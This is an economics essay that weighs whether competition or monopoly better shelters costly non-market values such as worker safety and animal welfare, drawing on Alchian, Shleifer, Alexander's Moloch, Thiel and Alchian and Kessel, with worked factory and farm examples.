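# Whether competition or monopoly better protects non-market values from optimisation pressure

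## The question and its terms

Non-market values are things people care about that prices do not fully reward, such as honesty, charity, leisure, basic science and the safety of strangers. Economists disagree about whether these values fare better when firms compete hard or when one firm controls the market. On one view, competition removes everything that does not help a firm survive, so only a sheltered firm can pursue other aims. *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the blogger Scott Alexander, is a widely read version of this view. On the opposite view, competition lets customers and workers leave for a firm that treats them better, while a monopolist pursues its own ends unchecked. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up both views because the companies that build AI systems compete with one another.

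This dispute is part of a much older one about the morality of competition. Ergen and Kohl (2020), in *Rival views of economic competition*, drew on 1,117 works of economics and social science and sorted the moral arguments about competition into six categories: economic welfare, social order, distribution, freedom, human character and harm between persons. In each category they found arguments both for and against competition. Some of the disagreement is about ethics, but they note that much of it is about what competition actually does.

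### A factory with rivals and without

Suppose a woman owns a factory that makes steel hinges and wants to fit guards to the presses so that fewer workers lose fingers. A hinge costs her £10 to make, including what the money tied up in the factory could earn elsewhere. The guards would add 50p per hinge.

In the first case, she has ninety-nine rivals who make the same hinge, each selling 10,000 a year at £10. If she fits the guards and charges £10.50, her customers buy from a rival instead. If she fits them and still charges £10, she earns £5,000 a year less than each rival, and eventually she has to remove the guards or give up the factory.

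With no rivals and no way for new ones to enter, the hinge-maker raises her price from £10 to £12.50. Buyers then take 500,000 hinges a year instead of a million, and she earns £1.25 million more than she needs to stay in business. She could put guards on every press for £250,000 and still have £1 million left. She could also leave the presses bare and keep the £250,000, and a customer who objects would have no other hinge-maker to go to.

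Her workers could change the outcome in both cases. Even if she is the only seller of hinges, she may have to compete with other employers for press operators, who may quit over the missing guards. If she has ninety-nine rivals, some operators might accept a slightly lower wage to work at a guarded press. If that saved her 50p a hinge, it would cover the cost of the guards, and her rivals would have reason to install them too.

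Economists call the market with a hundred hinge-makers perfect competition. A textbook from Macmillan gives two necessary conditions for it: many producers, none with a large market share, and a standardised product. When firms can enter freely, profits draw new firms in and losses drive firms out until the price settles where profit is zero, as OpenStax's *Key Concepts and Summary* explains.

CORE Econ's *Glossary* defines economic profit as revenue minus all costs, including the opportunity cost of capital, which is what the owner's money would have earned in its next best use. A firm at zero economic profit therefore still pays its owner a normal return. This matters for the dispute because an owner who put up her own money can accept less than the normal return and buy guards with the difference, for as long as her savings and patience last, whereas one who borrowed the money has to pay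 the lender first.

A monopoly is a market with one seller, whose product has no close substitute. The monopolist can keep its profit only if something keeps new sellers out, such as a patent, a licence or costs that fall so steeply with size that a second firm could not compete.

Market power, a seller's ability to keep its price above cost, comes in degrees between these two extremes. The usual measure is the markup: the price minus the cost of making one more unit, divided by the price. For a seller that sets its most profitable price,

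(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

where P is the price, MC the cost of one more unit, and ε the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage of sales that the seller loses when it raises its price by one per cent. If each extra hinge costs £10, the lone hinge-maker's markup is 2.50 / 12.50, or 20 per cent, which implies an elasticity of five. For one of the hundred hinge-makers the elasticity is practically infinite, since any rise in price loses every buyer, and the markup is zero.

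The £1.25 million is rent, which here means profit above the normal return that keeps a firm in business. CORE Econ uses "economic rent" more broadly, for any benefit above a person's next best alternative. Slack is a firm's freedom to depart from the profit-maximising choice without going out of business. If R is a firm's revenue, C its full cost including the normal return, and v what it spends on some value other than profit, the firm can carry on indefinitely as long as R − C − v is not negative. Under perfect competition R equals C, so v has to be zero.

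Rent is the most common source of slack, but a firm can have one without the other. A rich donor or a patient lender can give slack to a firm that earns no rent. A firm with a large rent may have little slack if its shareholders will replace any manager who spends the money on other goals. Nguyen (2026), in *Is competition always the hero?*, points out that companies compete for investors as well as customers, and that investors often look only at growth and profit.

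Most real markets fall between perfect competition and monopoly. The textbook *The Economy* presents perfect competition as an idealisation that real markets typically do not match. Many markets have numerous sellers whose products differ slightly, which gives each seller some control over its price. Others, called oligopolies, have a few large sellers.

The AI side of the dispute involves both AI developers and AI deployers. AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train general AI models. AI deployers build such models into products and offer them to users. Some companies do both.

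### Where the pressure comes from

Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection or incentives push an actor to pursue one measured goal, such as profit, over everything else. Selection removes firms that do worse on that goal, whatever their owners wanted, while incentives influence the owners and managers who remain.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the American economist Armen Alchian explained how selection could operate without intelligence. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be a little later, although no traveller has planned anything. Likewise, firms that make positive profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever the reasons for their conduct. A hinge-maker who leaves her presses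 bare through absent-mindedness gains the same 50p as one who does it out of greed.

Alchian's test requires a firm only to do better than its actual competitors, which may be far from perfect. He compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. If all hundred hinge-makers fitted guards, the price would rise to £10.50 and all of them could stay in business. Free entry makes the test severe, because a newcomer using presses without guards could then sell at £10.40 and take their customers.

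He also warned against reading too much into survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. So if a firm has kept a generous custom for a century, that is weak evidence that the custom is profitable, or that it can survive competition, unless we know how many such firms there were at the start.

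Incentives can change what firms do without any of them going bankrupt. An owner who could earn £250,000 more by leaving off the guards has a reason to do so even if no one threatens her business. Competition can strengthen that reason, since a manager who fears for the firm will look harder for savings. The economist John Vickers, in *Concepts of Competition* (1995), discussed incentives for efficiency within organisations separately from selection between more and less efficient ones, and the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Productivity and competition* (2015) makes the same distinction in its survey of the evidence. According to the survey, competition pushes managers to become more efficient and shifts sales towards the more productive firms, while some of the others close. The survey adds innovation as another channel, perhaps the most important.

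The Authority was asking about productivity, the output that an economy gets from given inputs, and it counts the pressure as a benefit. But productivity figures do not separate waste from generosity. A safety guard that slows a press lowers measured output per hour, just as a badly laid-out workshop does. Whether the pressure that removes the bad workshop also removes the guard depends a good deal on who values the guard and who would pay for it.

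Monopoly separates the two sources of pressure. It removes most of the selection and leaves the owner's wish for money where it was.

### Three kinds of non-market value

**Values that customers will pay for.** Some buyers want hinges from a factory where nobody loses fingers and would pay £10.50 for them. Prices then reward the value in part, and rivalry may help it along, since firms compete on quality as well as on price. Two things can go wrong. The premium may be more than most buyers can or will pay: Nguyen gives the example of the fast-fashion company SHEIN, which reportedly made over £2 billion in the United Kingdom in 2024, 32 per cent more than the year before, in spite of heavy criticism of its environmental and labour record. Or buyers may be unable to see what they are paying for. When Boeing fitted larger engines to an old airframe to answer a new Airbus, the resulting 737 MAX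 needed a software system to correct how it flew, and Boeing did not adequately disclose that system to airlines or pilots. Passengers certainly value a safe aircraft, but they could not inspect this one. (Nguyen blames competitive pressure. Still, large airliners come mostly from two companies, so the case is one of oligopoly, a long way from the hundred hinge-makers.)

**Values that only the owner holds.** The owner may want something that no customer pays extra for. Economists call this a non-pecuniary benefit, meaning something other than money that an owner or manager gets from running a firm. The term covers both admirable and shabby aims, such as a clinic for the workers' children or a well-paid job for an idle nephew, so whether others should welcome the benefit depends on what the owner wants. She can pursue it only if she has enough slack.

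Real cases usually mix benevolence that pays for itself with benevolence that needs slack. Robert Owen ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland in the early nineteenth century, with shorter hours, schooling for children and adults, and provision for music and dancing. The economic historian Karl Polanyi, whom Ergen and Kohl quote at length, attributed the mills' profits mainly to the high productivity of rested and well-organised workers, which in his view outweighed the rise in real wages. If he was right, much of Owen's benevolence paid for itself, so a competitor interested only in profit could have copied that part, and only the rest needed slack.

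**Harms to third parties.** Suppose the factory also leaks oil into a river, and the people downstream neither buy hinges nor make them. This is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Customers do not pay to stop the leak, because it does not harm them. The owner does not either, unless she happens to care, and then she spends her own slack on it. The political theorists Shai Agmon and Samuel Bagg list pushing costs onto others as one way a firm in an ordinary market can raise its profits without making anything better. A firm can do this with or without rivals, though rivals may make it harder to stop. Economists usually propose remedies from outside the market, such as a tax on the harm. Externalities can also be benefits. The standard example is basic research, where the worry is that firms will do too little.

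A single practice can belong to all three kinds. The guards may please some customers, satisfy the owner's conscience and save the local hospital the cost of a few operations. An argument that competition protects the guards may hold for their value to customers but not for their value to the hospital.

### Four kinds of concentrated control

People also use "monopoly" loosely for several arrangements that share little except having fewer independent decision-makers than an open market.

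A **dominant firm** is the nearest to the textbook case of monopoly. It faces little competition in its own market, but it is subject to laws it did not write, its customers can buy less, and a new competitor may enter. People who fear such firms often worry about more than prices. Agmon and Bagg describe a school of antitrust thought, named after the American judge Louis Brandeis, that treats very large concentrations of economic power as dangerous in themselves, regardless of what happens to prices.

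An **agreement among rivals** leaves the firms separate and binds them on one point. When that point is price, the result is a cartel, a group of firms that collude to raise their joint profits. But the hundred hinge-makers could also agree to fit guards, and the antitrust waiver called for in 2026, legal permission for an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid, would let AI developers agree to slow down. Members still compete over everything else, and each can gain by quietly breaking the agreement while the others keep to it, a problem that a dominant firm acting alone does not have.

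A **state project** puts the work under a government, which can tax, legislate and use force, and which need not make a profit. CORE Econ distinguishes economic accountability, where a firm that ignores the people it affects loses money, from political accountability, which works through elections, oversight and consultation. A state project relies on political accountability, and how well this works varies enormously between states. Ownership can also matter separately from the lack of rivals. The Competition and Markets Authority summarises a study of American electricity by Fabrizio and colleagues (2004), which found that private generators facing competition were 20 per cent more productive than publicly owned utilities facing none, but only 5 per cent more productive than private generators facing none. These figures cover only efficiency, but they suggest that a finding about private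 monopolists may not apply to public ones.

A **single world authority** is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In the other three arrangements, a firm answers to courts, the parties to an agreement face firms that never signed it, and a state exists alongside other states, to which its citizens can sometimes move. A singleton would have nothing outside it. No rival could replace it, so it would have more slack than any monopolist in history, and people who disliked its choices would have nowhere else to go.

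## The case that competition strips out values that do not pay

The case against competition rests on selection, so it does not require owners to be greedy. Economists developed the idea to settle a dispute about their own methods, and other writers have since used it to explain how decent people end up running harsh businesses.

### Selection without greed

Selection can work only if firms differ, and they do, whether by design, habit or accident. As the unprofitable ones close, the typical firm changes even if no single firm does. Alchian compares this to plants on the sunny side of a building, where the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster.

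He also shows that asking owners what they do can be misleading. Suppose wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he has not adjusted his workforce. All of them may be telling the truth, but the firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive and the average number of workers per machine falls anyway. In the same way, an industry could become harsher without any owner becoming less kind, because firms with kinder owners closed more often.

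Imitation speeds up the loss of values that do not pay. Owners rarely know which course would be most profitable, so they copy what successful firms have in common, such as a customary markup or style of advertising. An owner who copies a successful rival may also copy its harshness, without knowing whether that contributed to its success.

Milton Friedman, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), made the stronger claim that firms behave as if they were maximising their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who does not solve the equations that describe the balls but plays as if he did, since otherwise he would not be an expert. Managers may in fact act from habit or chance, but a business whose conduct happens to maximise returns prospers and expands, while others tend to lose resources and survive only if someone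 supplies more from outside.

Blume and Easley note in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that most economic models assume firms maximise profit with full knowledge of technology and prices. Friedman was defending that assumption. He drew no moral from it, but if he was right, a firm that spends money on something unprofitable can last only while somebody keeps paying for it.

The two accounts differ on how well a firm must do to survive. For Alchian a positive profit is enough, so a firm that makes a comfortable profit can give part of it away. Under perfect competition the difference disappears, because a firm must achieve the best available result just to stay in business. But Alchian thought this way of reconciling the accounts relied on "a very implausible assumption". He also pointed out that selection works only on what firms have tried. A cheap and cruel practice therefore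 puts no pressure on firms in a trade if none of them has tried it.

### The humane egg farm

Suppose a hundred farms sell eggs by the crate to wholesalers who mix them together. The ordinary method costs £10 a crate, including a normal return on the owner's money. A humane method, which gives the hens more room, costs £11. Free entry holds the price at £10, so a humane farm loses £1 on every crate.

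Three things could keep it going. Customers might pay a premium, the farm's other costs might be lower than its rivals', or the owner might subsidise it. If p is the premium on each crate, s the saving on each crate, and g what the owner puts in each week, the farm survives as long as

10p + 10s + g ≥ 10

A premium of £1 would be enough, as would a combination of 40p from customers, 30p saved on feed and £3 a week from the owner.

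The saving helps less than it seems to. If it comes from the extra room itself, because healthier hens lay more, ordinary farms can copy it, and the humane method was never more expensive overall. If it comes from something unrelated, such as a clever manager, the farm could still earn £10 a week more by crowding its hens, so the owner is paying for their comfort by giving up that income.

An owner with £5,000 in savings can cover the loss for 500 weeks, or nearly ten years. Some owners can go on indefinitely. Suppose that £1.50 of the £10 is the normal return on money that the owner put in herself. She can accept 50p a crate instead, and the farm will never run out of cash. Her farm can therefore survive the competition, but her neighbours have three times as much to reinvest. If the market grows by 5 per cent a year and her farm stays the same size, her share of the market halves about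 every fourteen years, and a shrinking share of the country's hens live on her farm.

### Shleifer's five cases

Andrei Shleifer, in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), describes how competition can wear down ethical conduct before any firm fails. He assumes that a firm's owner cares about behaving ethically, and that ethical behaviour is a normal good, something people buy more of as their income rises. When rivals cut their costs through an unethical practice, the market price falls. This lowers the owner's income, so she spends less on ethical behaviour. Shleifer notes that the analysis is close to Gary Becker's 1957 study of discrimination.

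The egg farm shows how this works if the price starts above £10. Profit here means what the owner earns beyond a normal return.

| Price of a crate | Weekly profit, ordinary method | Weekly profit, humane method |
|---|---|---|
| £12.00 | £20 | £10 |
| £11.20 | £12 | £2 |
| £10.00 | £0 | −£10 |

The humane method costs the owner £10 a week at every price. At a price of £12, that is half of what she could earn above a normal return, and at £11.20 it is five-sixths. She may well abandon the method at £11.20, although she could still afford to keep it and likes her hens as much as before.

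Shleifer's first case is child labour. If children cost less to employ than adults for the same output, a firm that hires them can lower its prices. Its competitors then have to hire children too, close, or at least accept that refusing to hire them costs a larger share of a smaller profit. Parents also compete. A family that sends its children to work gains an advantage over its neighbours in competing for food or status, which puts pressure on the neighbours to do the same.

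In his second case, corruption, the effect of competition depends on the kind of bribe. When an official takes money to reduce the tax or tariff a firm owes, the firm's costs fall and its competitors have to match it. Both sides gain, so neither has a reason to tell the police. When an official demands extra money for a permit the firm is already entitled to, the firm's costs rise and it has a reason to complain, so competition among firms does not spread this kind of bribe. Competition among officials can spread it, because when senior officials auction posts that allow their holders to collect bribes, honest candidates cannot afford to bid.

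The next two cases, executive pay and the manipulation of earnings, are about competition for capital. During the technology bubble around 2000, an executive who could talk up a company's shares was extremely valuable to its shareholders, who could sell at the inflated price or use the shares to buy other companies. Firms therefore competed to hire these executives, even if they contributed nothing to profits. Manipulating earnings made it cheaper for a company to raise money, and Shleifer suggests that some young firms might not have survived without it. An established firm with a modest share price risked a takeover by a rival with an inflated one.

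The last case is the commercial activity of universities, which Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, had criticised in a book the year before. Universities run profitable sports teams, commercial research and online courses, at some risk to admissions standards, openness and the teaching of their own students. Unlike the objectionable practices in the other four cases, which cut costs, these bring in revenue. Universities want the money for their core work because they compete fiercely for professors and students, so competition can create this pressure even where no owner keeps the profits.

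Shleifer offers these cases as illustrations and does not compare more competitive industries with less competitive ones. Later researchers have attempted that comparison using firms' records and laboratory experiments. The cases about capital also depend on investors misjudging what shares are worth, so competition is only part of the cause. Shleifer does not condemn all five practices, and he writes that for some poor families the alternative to child labour is malnutrition.

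Shleifer doubts the usual remedies. He thinks most shoppers, for now, would rather save money on their shoes than ask who made them, though some economists expect customers to punish bad conduct in the long run. A subcontractor who refuses to hire children and waits for opinion to change will go out of business first. Persuasion and boycotts work better on companies with rents. Protesters can sway Nike, which earns rents from its name, and may slow the richest universities, but they can do little with a firm that has no rents. Governments can ban a practice, but he expects limited success where enforcement is weak.

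Shleifer still concludes that competition probably promotes ethical behaviour in the long run. He argues that competition is the main source of innovation and growth, and that richer societies will pay more for ethical conduct, through both private choices and law enforcement. Following Benjamin Friedman, he also argues that growth changes what people think is ethical, replacing tribal loyalties with a more universal morality.

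According to the paper, competition lowers the producer's income in the short run and raises everyone else's in the long run. The long-run remedy therefore has to come from customers and governments, though a few pages earlier he did not want to rely on them. Growth may well make them more reliable, since rich countries enforce their bans on child labour better than poor ones do. But he assumes that competition brings more growth than the alternatives, and he does not say how long the long run is. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole are among the critics of his short-run argument.

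### Alexander's Moloch

Alexander extended the argument well beyond firms. He uses the name Moloch, the god to whom parents in the Bible sacrifice their children, for a pattern he finds almost everywhere. People compete for something, and one of them discovers how to get more of it by giving up something else they all value. Those who make the sacrifice pull ahead, and the others have to follow or drop out. Once everyone has followed, their relative positions are the same as before, but the thing they valued is gone.

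His capitalist example is a sweatshop owner who would like to pay his workers more. Many of his rivals may want to as well, but none can raise wages without a firm guarantee that the others will not undercut him. X can stand for many things besides profit, and other examples involve no prices. Rats on a crowded island spend their lives competing for food, because the rats that do anything else leave fewer descendants. Local governments offer bigger and bigger favours to attract businesses.

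The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a series of posts in reply and accepts much of the theory. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, he counts fourteen examples in Alexander's essay and restates the general reasoning behind them, which is that optimising for X while indifferent to Y means working against Y, for every Y that uses resources.

If a competitor has a fixed amount of resources R and devotes x of it to X and y to Y, then x + y = R, and whatever goes to Y is unavailable for X. The competitor with the most X sets y to zero, even if nobody dislikes Y. Leisure takes hours, safety takes materials, and honesty loses sales that a lie would have won. Y survives if someone deliberately aims for it too, or if cutting it would also reduce X and competitors notice this in time.

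Stronger optimisation removes more of what people value. Some of these things survive because a less capable firm has not noticed that it could save money by cutting them, and a more capable competitor will notice. Alexander therefore regards most of the present protections as temporary. Spare resources run out. Cruelty is often inefficient, but better technology may change that. Competitors often have to please people in order to win, but they may find ways to win without doing so. He imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises their yields and makes drinkers ill. The growers will use it as long as the drinkers do not know and the government has not caught up. The one protection he trusts in the long run is coordination, with or without coercion, which is different from leaving each industry to a private monopolist.

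Zvi takes the reasoning to its limit, where competition destroys all value. That conclusion also requires value to be fragile, meaning that losing one essential component ruins the rest. Losing the hens' extra room clearly wouldn't do that, since the world would be a little worse but otherwise much the same. The premise is more plausible for something like consciousness, and more relevant to a distant future in which whole value systems compete. Alchian and Friedman both made much weaker claims.

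In the next post, *Perfect Competition*, he describes what he calls super-perfect competition, which is even harsher for producers. It has most of the features of perfect competition, but firms cannot freely enter and leave, so they end up producing too much and the price falls below the full cost. On a scale where monopoly is 0 and perfect competition is 1, he puts it above 1. His examples are ride-hailing apps and, at times, airlines. Too many companies paid heavily to enter these markets because they expected comfortable profits later.

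Suppose £3 of an ordinary egg farm's £10 cost per crate pays for sheds that have no other use. If farmers have built too many sheds, the price might drop to £8. An ordinary farm then loses £2 on every crate, but it would lose £3 by closing, so it stays open. A humane farm loses £3 whether it closes or not, so the next fall in price will close it. Under perfect competition the humane farmer could sell up and put her money into something else, but here most of it is in the sheds.

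### When the argument holds

The argument applies to values that cost money to uphold. Some do not, because the generous choice is also the profitable one. Polanyi thought this was largely true of Owen's mills. Competition may even spread such values. But that does little to protect the values that do cost money, and it can be hard to tell in advance which ones those are.

It also needs customers who do not care or do not know. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, one of several early replies, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that 95 per cent would be enough to change the outcome. That depends on who is 5 per cent unselfish. A slightly unselfish farmer is no better off, because selection does not depend on her motives. A customer who will pay 5 per cent more for the hens' sake raises the price of a crate from £10 to £10.50, and the extra 50p covers half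 the added cost of the humane method. If the wholesalers stopped mixing the eggs and labelled them honestly, improvements costing up to 50p a crate would survive, but more expensive ones would not.

When competition brings the price of a crate down from £12 to £10, the £20 a week that one farmer used to earn goes to her customers, who can spend it on the hens, on a local hospital or on more eggs. So within a single market, competition moves the choice of how to spend that money from the owner to many buyers, who may care more or less than she did.

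*Perfect Competition* supposes that every market is perfectly competitive, including the market for labour. Customers are also workers, so competition would drive their wages down to subsistence and leave them nothing to spend on what they value. But competition pushes wages that low only if workers are so plentiful that an employer can always find another at a bare living wage, and rising incomes in rich countries have generally come with smaller families. The paper acknowledges that universal perfect competition is an "incredibly strong and alien assumption".

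Brendan Long, a reader who commented on the series, made a related objection to the sweatshop example. If the workers owned the sweatshop, they still could not raise their own pay, because they would face the same rivals. The question, he argued, is why they do not leave for better work, and his answer was that there is too little competition for their labour or there are too many barriers to leaving. The reply was that changing jobs or industries is often prohibitively expensive, which is why the series introduced super-perfect competition. If both are right, the sweatshop combines intense competition among sellers with weak competition for workers, and it is poor evidence against competition in general.

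### Why so much survives

The argument also holds only if competition is close to perfect. Zvi himself asks why, if Alexander is right, there is so much left to enjoy. Most people in crowded and poor societies have had some life outside work. Coffee is not generally poisonous. Local governments pass plenty of rules that businesses dislike, and kingdoms do not always expand until they break. He answers that competition is almost never perfect, and that people despair because they imagine it is.

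*Imperfect Competition* (Zvi, 2019) uses the farmers' market as its main example of imperfect competition, though it was also the top result when Zvi searched for an example of perfect competition. The cheeses and ciders differ from stall to stall and from batch to batch, so shoppers have to taste them to judge their quality, and many become loyal to one producer. The farmers know little about pricing. They have no boss threatening to fire them and no shareholders pressing them for more profit. A farmer who loves extra-sharp cheddar will make it even if something else would earn her more.

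Supermarkets compete harder, but even they are far from the perfect competition described in textbooks. In one comparison, identical packets of butter cost $3.19 in one New York shop, $3.79 a block away and $4.49 two blocks away, because shoppers care about distance and do not check every price. When prices can differ like this, sellers can pursue aims other than profit. If a humane egg farm has a good enough pitch to charge £10.60, its owner has to make up a shortfall of only £4 a week.

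These examples support him up to a point. If perfect competition destroys all value, then the survival of some value shows that competition is imperfect, but not that the imperfections saved any particular value. Shoppers at the farmers' market pay more for better food, so competition there rewards something they want. Food-safety laws protect coffee drinkers, as well as luck. The cheddar is a better example, because the farmer makes it for her own satisfaction, and loyal customers and a nearby market allow her to.

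He also argues, in *Perfect Competition*, that people with no slack stop maintaining things and stop raising the next generation properly, so an order without slack collapses at the next shock. On this view, some slack helps an organisation survive, and ruthless competitors do well mainly while conditions stay the same. He allows that shocks might cease in a static, technologically advanced future, and that this protection would then disappear.

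Zvi also suspects, though he admits he has not justified this, that people usually give up what they value to be seen doing so, and only rarely to become more efficient. A manager might strip out every comfort to look serious to his superiors even though the firm is in no danger. Market selection would not explain this behaviour, and a larger profit would not necessarily stop it.

The imperfections also don't last for ever. Zvi remarks that most food once came from markets like the farmers' market, and now most of it comes from supermarkets. He imagines transport becoming so cheap, and shoppers so well informed, that location no longer matters. The cheddar-maker would then compete with every other cheese-maker in the country, and could go on making her favourite only if enough strangers liked it as much as she did.

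## The case that monopoly profit shelters other values

Cheap transport could end the cheddar-maker's freedom, because distance is what protects her from rivals. A monopolist is more secure because no rival can reach its customers, and it can afford things that competition would have forced it to give up. Whether it pays for them depends on who owns it and what that owner has to sacrifice.

### The only egg farm on the island

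Suppose a single farm supplies all the eggs on an island, where shops buy Q crates a week at a price of P pounds, and

Q = 100 − 5P

With free entry, the price would settle at £10 a crate and the shops would buy 50 crates a week. A lone farmer earns the most by charging a price halfway between her cost per crate and £20, the price at which nobody buys. With the ordinary method, which costs £10 a crate, she charges £15, sells 25 crates and earns £125 a week above a normal return. With the humane method, which costs £11, she charges £15.50, sells 22.5 crates and earns £101.25 above a normal return.

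She can therefore give her hens more room for as long as she likes, without needing savings or a patient lender. But the extra room costs her £23.75 a week, almost a fifth of her rent. As with the lone hinge-maker's guards, the rent makes the humane method affordable but doesn't give anyone a reason to choose it.

The British economist John Hicks thought that monopolists would take much of their reward as ease. "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life," he wrote in 1935. Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, quote his reasoning. Profit often changes little on either side of the best output, so finding that output exactly may be more trouble than it is worth. If the island's farmer charges £14 out of habit, she earns £120, only £5 less than the most she could. A farmer with ninety-nine rivals who charged £1 too much would sell nothing. (Economists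 later looked for the quiet life among American managers whom new laws protected from takeovers.)

By the same arithmetic, a monopolist can be generous on price at little cost. If the farmer takes £1 off each crate because the islanders are poor, she gives up £5 a week and they gain £27.50. Making the hens more comfortable, however, raises the cost of every crate, so even the first extra penny per crate takes about 25p a week from her profit. Hicks's argument therefore explains why a monopolist might be careless about prices, but it gives much less reason to expect roomy sheds, or guards on a factory's presses.

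### Thiel's claim for Google

The best-known recent defence of monopoly is in *Zero to One* (2014), which Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, wrote with Blake Masters. Thiel describes restaurant owners in Mountain View, California, who each have dozens of close competitors. An owner who sells cheap food at low margins can probably pay only the minimum wage, and may have a grandmother work the till and children wash the dishes. Thiel contrasts them with Google, which had no serious competitor in search and so could care about its workers, its products and the wider world. Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), on Slate Star Codex, quotes the main claim: "Monopolists can afford to think about things other than making money; non-monopolists can't."

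TheBlaze's *Why Does One of the World's Most Successful Entrepreneurs Believe Monopolies Are* (2014) reports that Thiel uses "monopoly" to mean a company so good that nobody else offers a close substitute, excluding illegal bullies and firms that governments favour. A company can reach this position through technology ten times better than anyone else's, a network that grows more useful as people join, costs that fall as it gets bigger, or a strong brand.

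Thiel accepts that customers pay for all this. Truth on the Market's *Peter Thiel on the Virtues of Monopoly* (2014) reproduces much of a newspaper essay adapted from the book, in which he writes that monopoly profits come from customers and that a monopolist in an unchanging world would only collect rent. He answers that new monopolies bring new products and then displace the old ones, as Apple's phones weakened Microsoft's hold on operating systems.

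That answer weakens his claim about ethics. If a better monopoly may soon replace Google, then Google has to defend itself, and any money it spends on other aims leaves less for its defence. Alexander notices that Google seems to work hard at staying competitive, perhaps because advertisers could move to Facebook or to something new. He suggests this might rescue Thiel's position. If competition never goes away entirely, the most monopolistic companies that exist may be close to the right balance, partly because they still face some competition.

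Thiel's own examples also include sellers that have market power but still face constant pressure to compete. The best restaurants do not sell interchangeable products, as the farms in textbooks do, yet he says competition for Michelin stars can drive their chefs crazy. High prices do not give a firm slack if it has to spend the extra revenue on staying ahead.

Google shows at most that a monopolist can have room for other aims. Thiel took its motto, "Don't be evil", to be partly a branding ploy, and he did not compare Google's conduct with that of companies facing more competition. Alexander objects that a monopoly also loses the pressure to keep prices low, service good and working conditions tolerable. He adds that Thiel once supported floating settlements to break the monopoly of existing states, so Thiel presumably does not trust every monopolist with this freedom.

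### Who buys the monopoly

Alchian and the Chicago economist Reuben Kessel wanted to explain Hicks's quiet life because the usual theory did not predict it. If owners care only about money, a monopolist should pursue it as hard as any competitor. A badly run monopoly may survive where a badly run competitor would go bankrupt, but Alchian and Kessel argue that if investors can trade the right to the monopoly, whoever can make the most money from it will buy it. They make an exception for monopolies that nobody can transfer, such as the singer Bing Crosby's voice.

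At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, the profits from the island's egg monopoly are worth £130,000 under the ordinary method but only £105,300 under the humane one. A buyer who would use the ordinary method can therefore offer the humane farmer up to £24,700 more than her own profits are worth. She may refuse if she owns the farm outright, but if she manages it for shareholders, they may accept the offer.

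Turning down the offer need not be a mistake, because the farmer is giving up profit for something else she wants, her hens' welfare. Alchian and Kessel assume that people maximise satisfaction, which can come from friends, esteem or quiet as well as from money, and that they choose less of anything when they must give up more to get it.

But an owner with rivals can do the same by accepting a lower return. On the island, the humane method costs the farmer about £1 per crate sold, much as it does on the mainland. Alchian and Kessel conclude that, if no other factor were involved, monopolists and competitors would indulge their tastes equally. Shleifer would disagree, since he expects an owner with a higher income to spend more on ethical conduct at the same price. Alchian and Kessel looked instead for something that makes such conduct cheaper for monopolists.

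### When extra profit is worth nothing to the owner

They point to the limits that governments put on profit. Most monopolies depend on the state to keep competitors out, and the state can withdraw that protection. "Their cardinal sin is to be too profitable," they write. Regulators respond to high profits by cutting prices, so an owner whose profit has reached the limit gains nothing by saving money.

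Suppose the island's council allows the farmer to keep £90 a week and sets her price accordingly. If she reports costs of £10 a crate, she gets a price of about £12.35. If she uses the humane method and reports costs of £11, she gets £14 and sells 30 crates. Her profit is £90 either way, so the humane method costs her nothing, and her customers pay for it with an extra £1.65 a crate. If the limit were £110, she would bear part of the cost, because the humane method can never earn her more than £101.25, and she would give up £8.75 a week to use it.

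The council has no rival farm to compare her with, so it cannot easily judge which costs are necessary. With the ordinary method and a price of £14, she could spend the same £30 a week on carpets for her office and still keep £90. Alchian and Kessel expected public utilities, such as electricity and water companies, to have thicker rugs, longer holidays and more agreeable staff. They also expected these companies to give more to education, science and charity, because giving costs them less. By the same reasoning, an employer loses less by indulging a prejudice when the extra profit from hiring fairly would go to somebody else.

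An electricity company's workers might gain from this arrangement, since a manager who cannot keep the savings has less reason to fire people or cut wages when business is bad. Alchian and Kessel doubted that the benefits would be shared evenly. People within the firm fight over how to spend the surplus, and senior people usually win, so the perks tend to suit them.

Their argument extends to large firms without a formal profit limit. They thought General Motors behaved somewhat like a regulated monopoly because it had to worry that high profits would provoke the government. If they were right, some of the latitude Thiel saw at Google may have come from the risk of an antitrust case as well as from the lack of competitors. In that case, protecting Google from the government would make it less generous.

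The shelter also fails when a firm's profit falls below its limit, as happens when a utility's costs rise faster than its permitted prices. Every pound spent on other things then comes out of its owners' income again. Alchian and Kessel expected such firms to cut back, and gave the declining railways as an example. So a value that relies on a capped profit may disappear in the first long period of inflation, even if no new competitor appears.

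Becker, commenting on the paper, proposed a way to measure how much owners take in forms other than money. For example, a firm might have $100 of capital when the normal return is 5 per cent. A monopoly might raise its yearly income from $5 to $10, but regulators limit the owner to $5 in money, and he takes another $3 worth of satisfaction from running the firm. Buyers would pay $160 for the firm, since $8 is 5 per cent of $160. The money return on that price is only about 3 per cent, and the shortfall of about 2 points measures the owner's non-money return.

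Becker's figures also suggest who will buy such a firm. Someone who cares only about money would pay $100 for the $5. The buyer who pays $160 is whoever gets the most satisfaction from spending the firm's money, whether a philanthropist or a snob.

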